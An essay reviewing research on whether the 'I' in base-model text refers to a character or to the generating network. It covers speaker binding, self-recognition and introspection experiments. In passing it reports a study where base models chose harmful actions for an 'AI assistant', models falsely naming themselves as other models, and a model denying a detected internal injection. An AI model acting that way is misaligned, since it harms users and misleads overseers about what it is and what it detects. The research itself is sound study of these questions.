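Pythia and OLMo are very small by current standards. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) cover far more models, but their method reveals less about the speaker. They gave a questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, 82 of them base models, some with 70 billion parameters. The sample includes 67 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version.

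The questionnaire has two scales of 24 items. One covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions that an assistant isn't supposed to have, with items such as "I tend to be lazy". The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy." Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more agreement. Post-training raised the warmth score in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. It changed the distress score by only 0.04 on average, with large shifts in both directions.

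Base models often fail to answer questionnaires. In a pilot test, plain completion produced a usable answer about half the time. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore restricted sampling so that a base model could output only the whole numbers on the response scale. Every reply was then valid, but it consisted only of a number, such as 2 or 6. The "I" in an item like "I tend to be lazy" came from the questionnaire, not the model.

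A numerical answer doesn't show who is answering. If half of the plausible respondents would give the item on laziness a 2 and the other half a 6, a base model that reproduced this mixture would average 4, as would a model whose respondents all chose 4. Each item also had its own prefix, so the respondent who called himself lazy did not have to be the same person as the one who was happy about little things. Šekrst similarly points out that forced numbers hide what a base model would have written if left to continue freely.

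Plisiecki and colleagues used two prompts, one that simply asks for answers to a questionnaire and another that asks for the answers of a typical human. Base models agreed with the distress items slightly more under the second prompt, by 0.09 on average. This might seem to show that base models distinguish themselves from people, and the researchers describe it as a difference between the model's answers for itself and its answers for a simulated person.

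For post-trained models, that description may be fair. One Qwen assistant with 35 billion parameters scored 0.08 on the distress scale when answering for itself, but agreed with distress items much more often (by 0.37) when answering for a typical human. Its base version showed almost no difference. However, the plain prompt never mentions a language model. It reads "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire", and most respondents to such questionnaires are human. A base model could produce the gap by treating the two prompts as different documents. For instance, a person filling in a form may want to make a good impression, while someone describing the typical human has no such motive.

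The base models' scores are also less reliable. A common measure of how well a scale's items agree with each other, with a maximum of 1, was 0.62 for the distress scale in base models and 0.87 in post-trained ones. A base model that agrees with the distress items also tends to agree with the warm ones, which partly reflects a habit of choosing high numbers, so it would be risky to read base models' answers as descriptions of themselves. The 0.20 rise in warmth is better supported, but it includes any effect of the chat format, which only the post-trained models used.

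### Larger models and real conversations

A long transcript with several speakers is a different kind of prefix from a single question or questionnaire item. Kang and colleagues ran the closest test on larger base models, a comparison of human turns that included base models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model wrote the next human turn eight times for each of 4,185 contexts, about half of them from chats between people and AI assistants. The base models received each conversation in its natural format, without instructions.

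In the chats with assistants, an AI says "I" in the prefix and a person speaks next, so a base model has to switch speakers. The base models assigned real human turns about the same probability as their own samples, so they usually seem to make the switch.

An occasional wrong speaker would barely change the average loss per token. Suppose one in ten of a model's turns came from an AI when it should have come from a person, and the other nine matched human writing perfectly. The model would then give each real human turn nine tenths of the probability that a perfect model would give it. That adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss for the whole turn. In a turn of thirty tokens, the increase is less than 0.004 per token, far below the differences between models. To find these errors, someone would have to read the samples and record who each "I" refers to.

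Kang and colleagues don't count it as an error when the speaker differs between repeated samples, as when Dana is a nurse in one run and a patient in another. The same applies to Šekrst's bare frame. The text establishes only that somebody has asked the person after "A:" a question, so 25 samples can contain 25 different people, who needn't give the same answer. To keep one speaker, Kang and colleagues recommend putting a long life story in the prefix, or adding each new trait to the text before sampling again. They warn that base models can still lose track of what a speaker wants over a long conversation.

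*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compares base and assistant checkpoints as starting points for training a model to write the user's side of a chat. Models trained from base checkpoints generally did better. They sounded more like real people and were better at ending a conversation, though both groups were about equally good at staying in the user's role. All of these models had extra training on user turns, so the results don't show what a base model would do without it, but they do suggest that training as an assistant leaves habits that are hard to remove.

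### "I" in reported speech

When Mike copies Dana's sentence into his forum post, a model has to work out that "I left at midnight" is hers before it can continue the thread sensibly. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested something similar with single sentences. In one of their examples, the narrator is a student called Stephen, who has a friend called Adam. The passage ends in one of two ways:

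- Adam says that I will get good grades on the final exams.
- Adam says "I will get good grades on the final exams".

The model's task is then to identify who will get good grades. The answer is Stephen in the version without quotation marks, because he is telling the story, and Adam in the other version. To make the task harder, the passage describes Adam either as a friend who always encourages Stephen or as someone who gets better marks than everyone else and brags about it. The bragging makes Adam the more natural answer, but it shouldn't affect what "I" refers to.

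The dataset has 100 such sentences for "I", each in four versions. Without quotation marks, the four models averaged 99 percent correct. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged more than 94 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 89 percent. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 78 percent of the time when the story pointed to the person quoted, but only 17 percent when the story pointed to the narrator, because it usually chose the narrator despite the quotation marks.

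Oğuz and colleagues found that all the models did worse with "you" than with "I", and that most also did poorly with "here" and "tomorrow". In an earlier study of Turkish, where "I" can refer to the person whose speech is being reported even without quotation marks, language models interpreted the word very poorly, possibly because the test sentences left the pronoun out, as Turkish speakers often do.

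All four models in the English test are post-trained assistants from 2024, and they answered a multiple-choice question under explicit instructions. Their scores show that a language model can learn to tell Adam's "I" from Stephen's, but not how much of this ability comes from pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's errors could also come from either pretraining or post-training. The same items could be used to test a base model if the prefix ended with "The person who will get good grades is" and the experimenter compared the probabilities of the two names.

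## What measurements inside networks show about speakers

A base model's text can show that Mike's turns sound like Mike, but not whether anything inside the network marks a turn as his. To find out, researchers study the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. They often look for a direction, a pattern in those numbers that is stronger when, for example, the speaker is angry. They can then add the pattern to the activations while the network writes, a method called steering, and see whether the text changes. Without such a test, the direction might be a pattern that researchers can read but the network doesn't use.

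### Present speaker and other speaker

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, usually six to ten exchanges long, and assigned each speaker a random emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. The model was not allowed to name the emotions, so it had to convey them through tone and word choice. The researchers then relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and recorded Claude's activations. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

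For each of 171 emotions, this gave four directions.

| | Measured during the Human's turns | Measured during the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| The Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The two present-speaker directions for an emotion were highly similar, as were the two other-speaker directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker ones. Claude's network therefore represents an angry Human during the Human's turn much as it represents an angry Assistant during the Assistant's turn, and quite differently from an angry Human who is waiting for a reply.

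Sofroniew and colleagues got very similar directions when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, both in the bare transcript and when they presented the dialogue as a story that the Assistant was telling. Even in the story, the present-speaker directions applied to the character whose turn it was rather than to the Assistant as narrator. The researchers found no significant directions specific to the Assistant, though they could not rule out that Claude has some.

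When the user wrote "Hi, Claude", steering Claude with the present-speaker direction for fear made the Assistant write that it didn't know what to do or whom to tell. The other-speaker direction for fear made it reassure the user ("You're safe"), and the other-speaker direction for anger made it apologise.

Many of the steered replies were barely coherent, and their pronoun errors may only show that strong steering damages grammar. The reassuring reply continued "I'm here with me, in this room", which might suggest that the other-speaker directions help determine whom "I" and "me" stand for, but a present-speaker direction produced a similar error, "How can you help you".

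The other-speaker directions also seem to include the present speaker's likely reaction. The present-speaker directions closest to "the other speaker is angry" were those for sorry (similarity 0.36), guilty (0.34) and docile (0.33). During Dana's turn in the phone-in, the network's representation of Mike's fury might partly encode her readiness to apologise. However, Claude itself wrote the dialogues, so these pairings may reflect its writing habits.

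### A role that passes from speaker to speaker

If a network handles the phone-in this way, it uses the same direction for the current speaker's anger when the label changes from "DANA:" to "MIKE:", but the direction now represents Mike's anger instead of Dana's. Similarly, Kaplan's rule for "I" stays the same while the agent changes. This suggests that the network treats "I" as whoever has the current turn.

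The experiment supports this only indirectly, because Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions across whole turns and did not single out the pronoun. Kaplan's rule also identifies a particular person, whereas a present-speaker direction for anger indicates only that the speaker is angry. The direction is the same whether that speaker is Dana or Mike.

Another of their tests shows that the network represents some features of a turn before the turn begins. For eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the one expected in the reply, they measured emotions at the colon after "Assistant". These measurements correlated with the emotions in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for measurements at the end of the user's message. In a transcript, the corresponding place is the colon after "DANA", just before she says "I".

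The researchers also looked for a lasting record of each character's mood, which might have been the closest thing in the network to a representation of Dana. They trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from 15 possibilities, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. On dialogues outside its training data, its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues think the network may instead retrieve a character's mood from earlier tokens when needed. If so, nothing that corresponds to Dana has to stay active while Mike is talking.

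A representation of the current speaker doesn't prove that "I" refers to anyone. A subtitling program might store a colour for the current speaker, yellow for Dana and white for Mike. The stored colour changes with each turn, and altering it would make the lines appear in the wrong colour. But the "I" in Dana's line refers to her because she said it, whatever the program has stored. Claude's representations are far richer than a colour, but they too may only help to produce suitable words, and they would be the same whether Dana was a real caller or an invented one.

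The finding matters more to someone who thinks a system can give a word meaning by using it correctly. Anyone who uses "I" competently must distinguish the current speaker from the others, and Claude's network does something similar. Even so, a rule for using "I" doesn't give the word a referent if Dana is invented.

### What the base model shares

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, but not on the two-speaker test. They used a different set of emotion directions, taken from short stories about characters with a given emotion, and measured both models at the colon after "Assistant". The two models' emotional profiles correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally charged ones. Steering with these directions also shifted the base model's choices between activities.

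The story directions are more similar to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker directions. The base model therefore probably represents the present speaker's emotions in a similar way, as expected for a network trained on novels and conversations. No one has tested whether the base model represents the other speaker separately and reuses both representations for any pair of names.

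### Attaching facts to names

To write Dana's next turn, the network has to represent that the current speaker is angry and also attach "left at midnight" to Dana and "stayed" to Mike. Researchers call this kind of attachment binding, and they have studied it in base models.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, then asked which city one of them lives in. Their main experiments used a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights. They proposed that the network adds the same kind of tag, a binding ID, to a name and to the country that goes with it. For the country a in pair number k, the activation would be

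Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. A similar formula represents names, which have their own tags. To answer a question about Bob, the network finds the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the formula by changing the tags but not the countries. They estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over many texts, added it to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. If the proposal is right, the model should then answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the tags on the names instead should have the same effect, and swapping the tags on both names and countries should restore the original answers. The table gives the proportion of answers that were correct for the original text, after a correction for answers the model tends to give anyway.

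| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags swapped on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags swapped on the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tags swapped on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors in place of the tag difference | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

The most convincing result is that the model recovers when both sets of tags change, because this shows that the intervention had not simply confused it. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, but also a question-answering task for which models used a different mechanism.

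*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds that models use more than position to find the right item. Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and ten binding tasks, retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end of a text but was unreliable in the middle. The models combined it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word paired with the item, and a reflexive mechanism, which points to the item directly. The repeated label "DANA:" might therefore help the network find what Dana said an hour earlier in a long phone-in with a dozen callers.

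These experiments test how a network binds names to facts, but not how it binds speakers to their statements. "Alice lives in France" contains her name, but in "ALICE: I live in France", the network has to connect "I" with the speaker label. Feng and Steinhardt's method could test this step in a base model. An experimenter could write one turn in which Alice says she lives in France and one in which Bob says he lives in Thailand, swap the tags on the two countries, and let the model write Alice's next turn. If that turn included "Here in Bangkok, I take the boat to work", the swap would have changed what Alice says about herself. This would show that the network connects the pronoun with the label, but not that Alice exists.

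### Beliefs of a character and of a "self"

A speaker can also be wrong. If Dana says "I thought the bridge was open", the network has to distinguish what she believed from whether the bridge was open. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studied this distinction in two post-trained models. The title might suggest that the study found a separate representation of the model itself.

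In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained simple classifiers on the activations of individual attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier tokens. For many heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the classifiers could predict whether the statement was true. For most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but for a group in the middle layers their accuracy was above 80 percent.

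Steering again changed the answers. Without it, Mistral correctly answered only 33 percent of questions about false beliefs, such as the one Noor holds after missing the swap. Adding the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised accuracy to 66 percent, while a random direction left it at 33. Adding the false-belief direction also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 percent when the character's belief was true.

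The "self" in this study is the viewpoint of a reader who knows everything that happens in the story. The classifiers learned only to tell whether a statement was true in the story, though Zhu and colleagues take the first group of heads to show the model's own belief. A network needs that information to predict what happens when Noor serves the coffee, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. The stories are also in the third person, so this "self" never has a turn or says "I". The study is better evidence that networks can separate a character's view from the facts of a story than that they represent themselves.

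### Turns without names

All these mechanisms get less information when a transcript has no speaker labels. *Voices as Handles* (Xu, Zheng and Harwath, 2026) introduces a test called SpeakerBind, in which several users talk to one assistant in separate sessions and one of them later asks something like "What hobbies did I practice?" Different users mention different hobbies, so the answer depends on who "I" is. Across the test's three kinds of question, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 72 percent correct with speaker labels and 24 percent from the transcript alone. On questions like the hobbies one, its score fell from 57 percent with labels to almost zero without them.

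Xu and colleagues also replaced the written labels with vectors computed from voice recordings, and accuracy was 70 percent. When they kept the questioner's voice but paired the turns containing the answer with other people's voices, accuracy fell to 3 percent. The model was therefore using the voice vectors to work out whose statements answered a question about "I".

SpeakerBind is designed so that the topic of a turn doesn't reveal the speaker, but ordinary conversation offers more clues. In a separate test by the same researchers, GPT-5.6-terra had to count the speakers in 120 dialogues, 20 from each of six collections, with the speaker labels removed. It gave the exact number for about 34 percent of the dialogues and came within one for 72 percent. Turn boundaries were still marked, though they might not be in a block of plain text.

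Counting speakers and matching them to turns are different tasks. A model could miss someone who spoke once and assign every other turn correctly, or get the number right and mix up the speakers. But a model that can't distinguish four speakers from six can't reliably match each "I" to its speaker.

In a recorded conversation, somebody said each "I", even if a reader can't tell who. When a base model continues a transcript whose turns begin with dashes instead of names, there may be no fact about which speaker an "I" refers to. "I told you the river would rise" could come from Dana, Mike or a caller who hasn't spoken yet, and the rest of the continuation may never determine which. The network could still represent the present speaker as angry and write an angry turn, because representing the speaker's anger doesn't require identifying the speaker.

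## Whether the "I" can refer to the generator

Base models occasionally write sentences that are true of the network producing them. If one of these sentences began with "I", the generator would be a more plausible referent than it is in Dana's turn. But most of the reported cases are statements about a language model made by a character or by no particular speaker.

### A loop that ends in a language model

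OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating one sentence. In *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that such a loop could end with "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model". In one sample, janus was using GPT-3 to write documentation for a program. The text repeated the word "and" line after line, then continued, "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model."

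Alexander's explanation is that GPT-3's training text included discussions of its predecessor GPT-2, which had the same fault. People had posted samples of GPT-2's loops and commented on them. In that corpus, a long repetition was therefore evidence about who had written the text:

odds(machine : human, given the text) = odds(machine : human) × P(text | machine) / P(text | human)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine wrote one document for every 10,000 that people wrote. Suppose 2 percent of the machine's documents repeat a sentence twenty times, but only one in a million human documents do. Such repetition is then 20,000 times as likely in a machine's document as in a human one. That makes the odds two to one that a machine wrote a document containing it, so a remark about language models becomes a reasonable continuation.

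Neither of GPT-3's sentences contains "I", and the second names the wrong model. The explanation also doesn't require GPT-3 to have written the loop. The network receives only a string, so the remark would have been exactly as probable if a person had typed all the repetitions.

Other mistakes can have a similar effect. According to janus, characters start to question their world most often after an inconsistency, as when a woman in a Victorian story takes out a cell phone. A human author who wrote that might be writing about a dream or a simulation, so the characters begin to discuss whether they are in one. In one piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a professor describes spirits that are self-aware only on the pages of a book. But janus chose the story from many branching continuations, and Alexander then quoted the best parts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

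Base models can pick up evidence about authorship. When janus gave the base version of GPT-4 two forum comments, it assigned a probability of about 92 percent to the right author of one, the pseudonymous writer gwern, and about 6 percent to the right author of the other. Another forum user, Jacob Pfau, replied that gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. A model that can recognise gwern's style might also recognise a language model's, perhaps even its own. But the natural way to express this in a document is in the third person, as in "gwern wrote this" or "a language model wrote this".

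First-person claims are easier to explain in models trained on newer text, which includes conversations where a chatbot says "I am ChatGPT". The clearest evidence comes from assistants. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models tested claimed at least once to be a different model. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. The post suggests the models may have learned these names from chatbot text on the web or from training on another model's output.

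There is less evidence for base models. Šekrst's counts in *Who Put the I in AI?* show that OLMo seldom claimed to be an AI, although its corpus contained assistant transcripts. A report of a base model naming itself is also useful only if the model is in fact a base model. In *I thought this was a base model*, an undated post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complains that a model released as a base model already behaves like an assistant. One complaint isn't much evidence, but a developer who mixed assistant dialogues into pretraining could easily produce a "base" model that introduces itself by name.

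### The shopper and the sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the counter, but he never caught up. Eventually he realised the torn sack was in his own cart.

Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was about him. But he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess." No description of the culprit would have had the same effect unless he also believed it described him. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have been enough if he had forgotten his name.

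David Lewis made a related point in the same year with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every fact about their world, including what the god on each mountain does, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that believing something about oneself can mean ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than believing that the world is a certain way.

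GPT-3's remark about a transformer language model is at best like Perry's belief about the shopper with the torn sack. It is true of the generator, but it doesn't identify the generator as the source of the remark. Each repetition in the loop makes another more likely, much as Perry's trail thickened with each lap, and the remark does end the loop. But the loop ends because a different kind of document has become probable, which would also happen if someone else had written the repetitions.

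Perry's story also shows that "I" can refer without this kind of self-recognition. If he had stopped a clerk and said "I'm looking for whoever is making this mess", his "I" would have referred to him, even though he didn't know he was the one making it. So a generator's failure to recognise itself doesn't prove that "I" doesn't refer to it. But Perry would have been the speaker in that exchange. It still has to be shown that the generator is the speaker in a transcript, and a true sentence about a language model isn't enough to show that.

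### A turn under the model's own name

Suppose a guest on the phone-in is labelled DEEPSEEK V3.1, and the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 continues the transcript. The host asks the guest who made it, and the model writes, "I was made by DeepSeek." The sentence is true of both the guest and the network that wrote it. To see whether this is a coincidence, we can change either the label or the network. The answers below are imagined, but a good predictor would probably write them.

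| Label | Network that writes the turn | Answer | True of the model named in the label? | True of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEEPSEEK V3.1 | DeepSeek V3.1 base | "I was made by DeepSeek." | yes | yes |
| DEEPSEEK V3.1 | Llama 3.1 base | "I was made by DeepSeek." | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 base | "I was made by OpenAI." | yes | no |

The answer changes if the label changes, but not if another company's network replaces this one. In the first row, the sentence is true of the network only because someone happened to choose that label for that run.

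Even when the guest shares the network's name, the match is inexact. "DeepSeek V3.1" usually means the assistant that people talk to, and the base model is an earlier stage of it. The base model's training text was also collected before anyone could publish a description of the finished system, so the network has to base the character on text about earlier models, other chatbots and fictional machines. If the guest says that it can search the web, this may be true of the assistant but false of the network writing the turn.

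*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that an AI character depends on such text. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different content about AI, then measured how often each base model chose a harmful action for an "AI assistant". The rate varied with the corpus, and adding stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it much more than filtering out existing discussion of AI did. A model's training data shapes the assistant in its text, just as it shapes Dana. This doesn't mean that the model has examined itself and reported what it found.

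The guest's "I" could be about the generator by more than accident only if the guest's statements depended on facts about the run that the label and the rest of the text don't supply. Researchers have tested two abilities that might make this possible: recognising one's own text and reporting on one's own internal state.

### Own role and own text

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* tests whether models treat messages in their own role differently. The researchers placed the same short description in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two, a difference the researchers call a self-index. They then asked the models who had written the message. Seven models identified the assistant messages as their own, and all seven had the self-index. If identification and the self-index were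 unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be 0.004.

One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own role and at most 0.07 for the others. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the index, the model stopped claiming the messages as its own. When they added that part to a user message, the model became more likely to claim it. They found both effects in all six models they edited.

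But the researchers had written the descriptions. The models were claiming messages they hadn't generated, because the chat template assigned those messages to the assistant. The self-index therefore follows role rather than authorship. This could matter for an assistant's "I", which always appears in the same role. But all 25 models were chat models, and a base model continuing the phone-in has no role of its own for such an index to mark.

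Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether models, including a base model, could recognize text they had written. They showed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. A model succeeded if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human-written version, so guessing would score 50 percent.

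| Type of text | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Continuations of human texts | 48.5% | 65.8% |

The base model did no better than chance. The chat model did better on every set, though its 52.3 percent could also be due to chance. In another test, the models had to choose between two texts. The base model scored worse on news summaries before the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, because its own summaries tended to be longer and it treated length as a sign of another author. Even the chat model mostly failed to distinguish its text from that of other assistants once the lengths were equal, so it may have recognised the way assistants write more than its own style.

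A good base model should find it difficult to tell its own output from human text. If its probabilities exactly matched those of human text, sampling at temperature 1 would produce each passage as often as people write it. The ratio P(text | machine) / P(text | human) would then be 1 for every passage, and no reader, including the model itself, could do better than guess. Loops and other errors move the ratio away from 1, as does sampling at a low temperature.

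A model might still respond to its own text without being able to answer a question about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a response in the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read other assistants' answers. The base version showed no such gap between the same two sets of answers, but it hadn't written either set, so this didn't test how it responds to its own writing.

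Their experiment with OLMo 3 is more informative, because each checkpoint read text it had generated itself. The 32-billion-parameter base model again showed essentially no gap. A gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only when the text was in an assistant turn. After the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the gap also appeared in user turns and plain text.

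G. and Lindsey did find one effect of self-generated text in a base model. When the base version of Llama continued web text at a low temperature, the entropy of its predictions fell as the text grew longer, but at temperature 1 it stayed roughly level. Low-temperature sampling keeps choosing likely tokens, and a run of unsurprising tokens makes the next prediction more confident. The effect comes from how the text was sampled, and the same predictable text typed by a person would also produce it.

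### Reports on the network's own state

The guest might also say something about the run itself, such as "I nearly used a different word just then." The probabilities the network computed would show whether this was true. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models have special access to such facts about themselves, using 21 open models, including base versions from several families.

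In their first experiment, Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed in one word and measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If model A can use its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model B. Several OLMo base models suited this comparison because they differed only in their random initial weights.

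Model A's answers predicted model B's probabilities about as well as they predicted A's own. The more similar two models were, the more closely their results were related, but being the same model gave no additional advantage. The researchers reached the same conclusion in a second experiment on word prediction. So when a model's answer about English agrees with its own probabilities, it is probably because both reflect what the model learned about English.

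In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed each model's internal state by steering it with its own activations for a word such as "bread", then asked whether it detected an injected thought. A report counts as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. The model also must not be able to infer that state from what it has already written, as it could if it had started writing about bread.

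Claude Opus 4.1, a post-trained model, detected and named the injected word in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting and never reported an injection when there hadn't been one. The base models often reported injections in trials without any. After subtracting these false alarms, Lindsey found that no base model scored above zero.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. The base model reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials with one and 42.3 percent of trials without one, so its "yes" was uninformative. At one of the strengths tested, the post-trained version reported only 10.8 percent of injections, but its "yes" was informative because it raised no false alarms. In OLMo, too, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on preferences between answers.

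The base model's answers make sense as dialogue. If a researcher in a story asks an AI whether it detects an injected thought, "yes" is a plausible next line regardless of what has happened to the network. The post-trained Gemma behaved similarly. It began to report injections that hadn't occurred when the experimenters rewrote the exchange as a narrative about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob.

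A later paper, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argues that models that can do the task detect a disturbance without detecting what it is about, and then make up the content. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". A model can also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that usually denied any injection, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

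A base model's failure to report an injection therefore doesn't show that its network contains no trace of one. The trace might exist without affecting what the character says. But the character's "I" would then still be unconnected to the state of the run, and any argument that "I" refers to the generator depends on that connection.

### Producing the word and speaking

Someone may reply that these abilities don't matter, because the best argument for the generator is about causes. Dana doesn't exist, so she can't have produced her "I". If the label is BARACK OBAMA, the real Obama had no part in the text either. The person who typed the prefix didn't choose the word. If "I" has to refer to something that produced the token, the generator seems to be the only candidate left.

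If someone prints the phone-in, the printer produces every "I" on the page, but none of them refers to the printer. The network, unlike a printer, largely determines what the words will be, but that isn't enough to make "I" refer to it. An actor who improvises a scene as Dana makes up the whole story about leaving home at midnight, and her "I" still refers to Dana, or to nobody. The producer rule fails for the two callers for the same reason.

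The defender can still argue that a generator, or a hidden agent behind the characters, might stop performing and speak for itself, as an actor can. But talk about being a language model wouldn't be a reliable sign of this, since characters talk that way too. It would be stronger evidence if a base model's speakers, whatever their labels, kept making correct statements about the probabilities in the current run that nobody could work out from the text. Song and colleagues tested whether base models have a much weaker form of access to their own probabilities and didn't find it.

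Accurate reports about the generator might not be necessary for "I" to refer to it, and they wouldn't be sufficient. Some printers can print a page that says "I am low on ink". It seems natural to take this "I" to refer to the printer, because the manufacturer set up the message to report on the machine and customers read it that way. If a broken sensor makes the message false, it is still about the printer. If a novel printed on the same machine contains the sentence "I am low on ink", the "I" refers to the narrator, even if the cartridge is nearly empty.

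I think this example shows that "I" could refer to a generator if its makers and readers established that use of the word. Post-training and a chat template may come close to establishing it for an assistant. Pretraining on interviews and forum threads doesn't, because it gives the base model no turn reserved for the machine. When the guest called DEEPSEEK V3.1 says "I was made by DeepSeek", the words have the same status as the sentence in the novel, and the label happens to match the machine that printed it.
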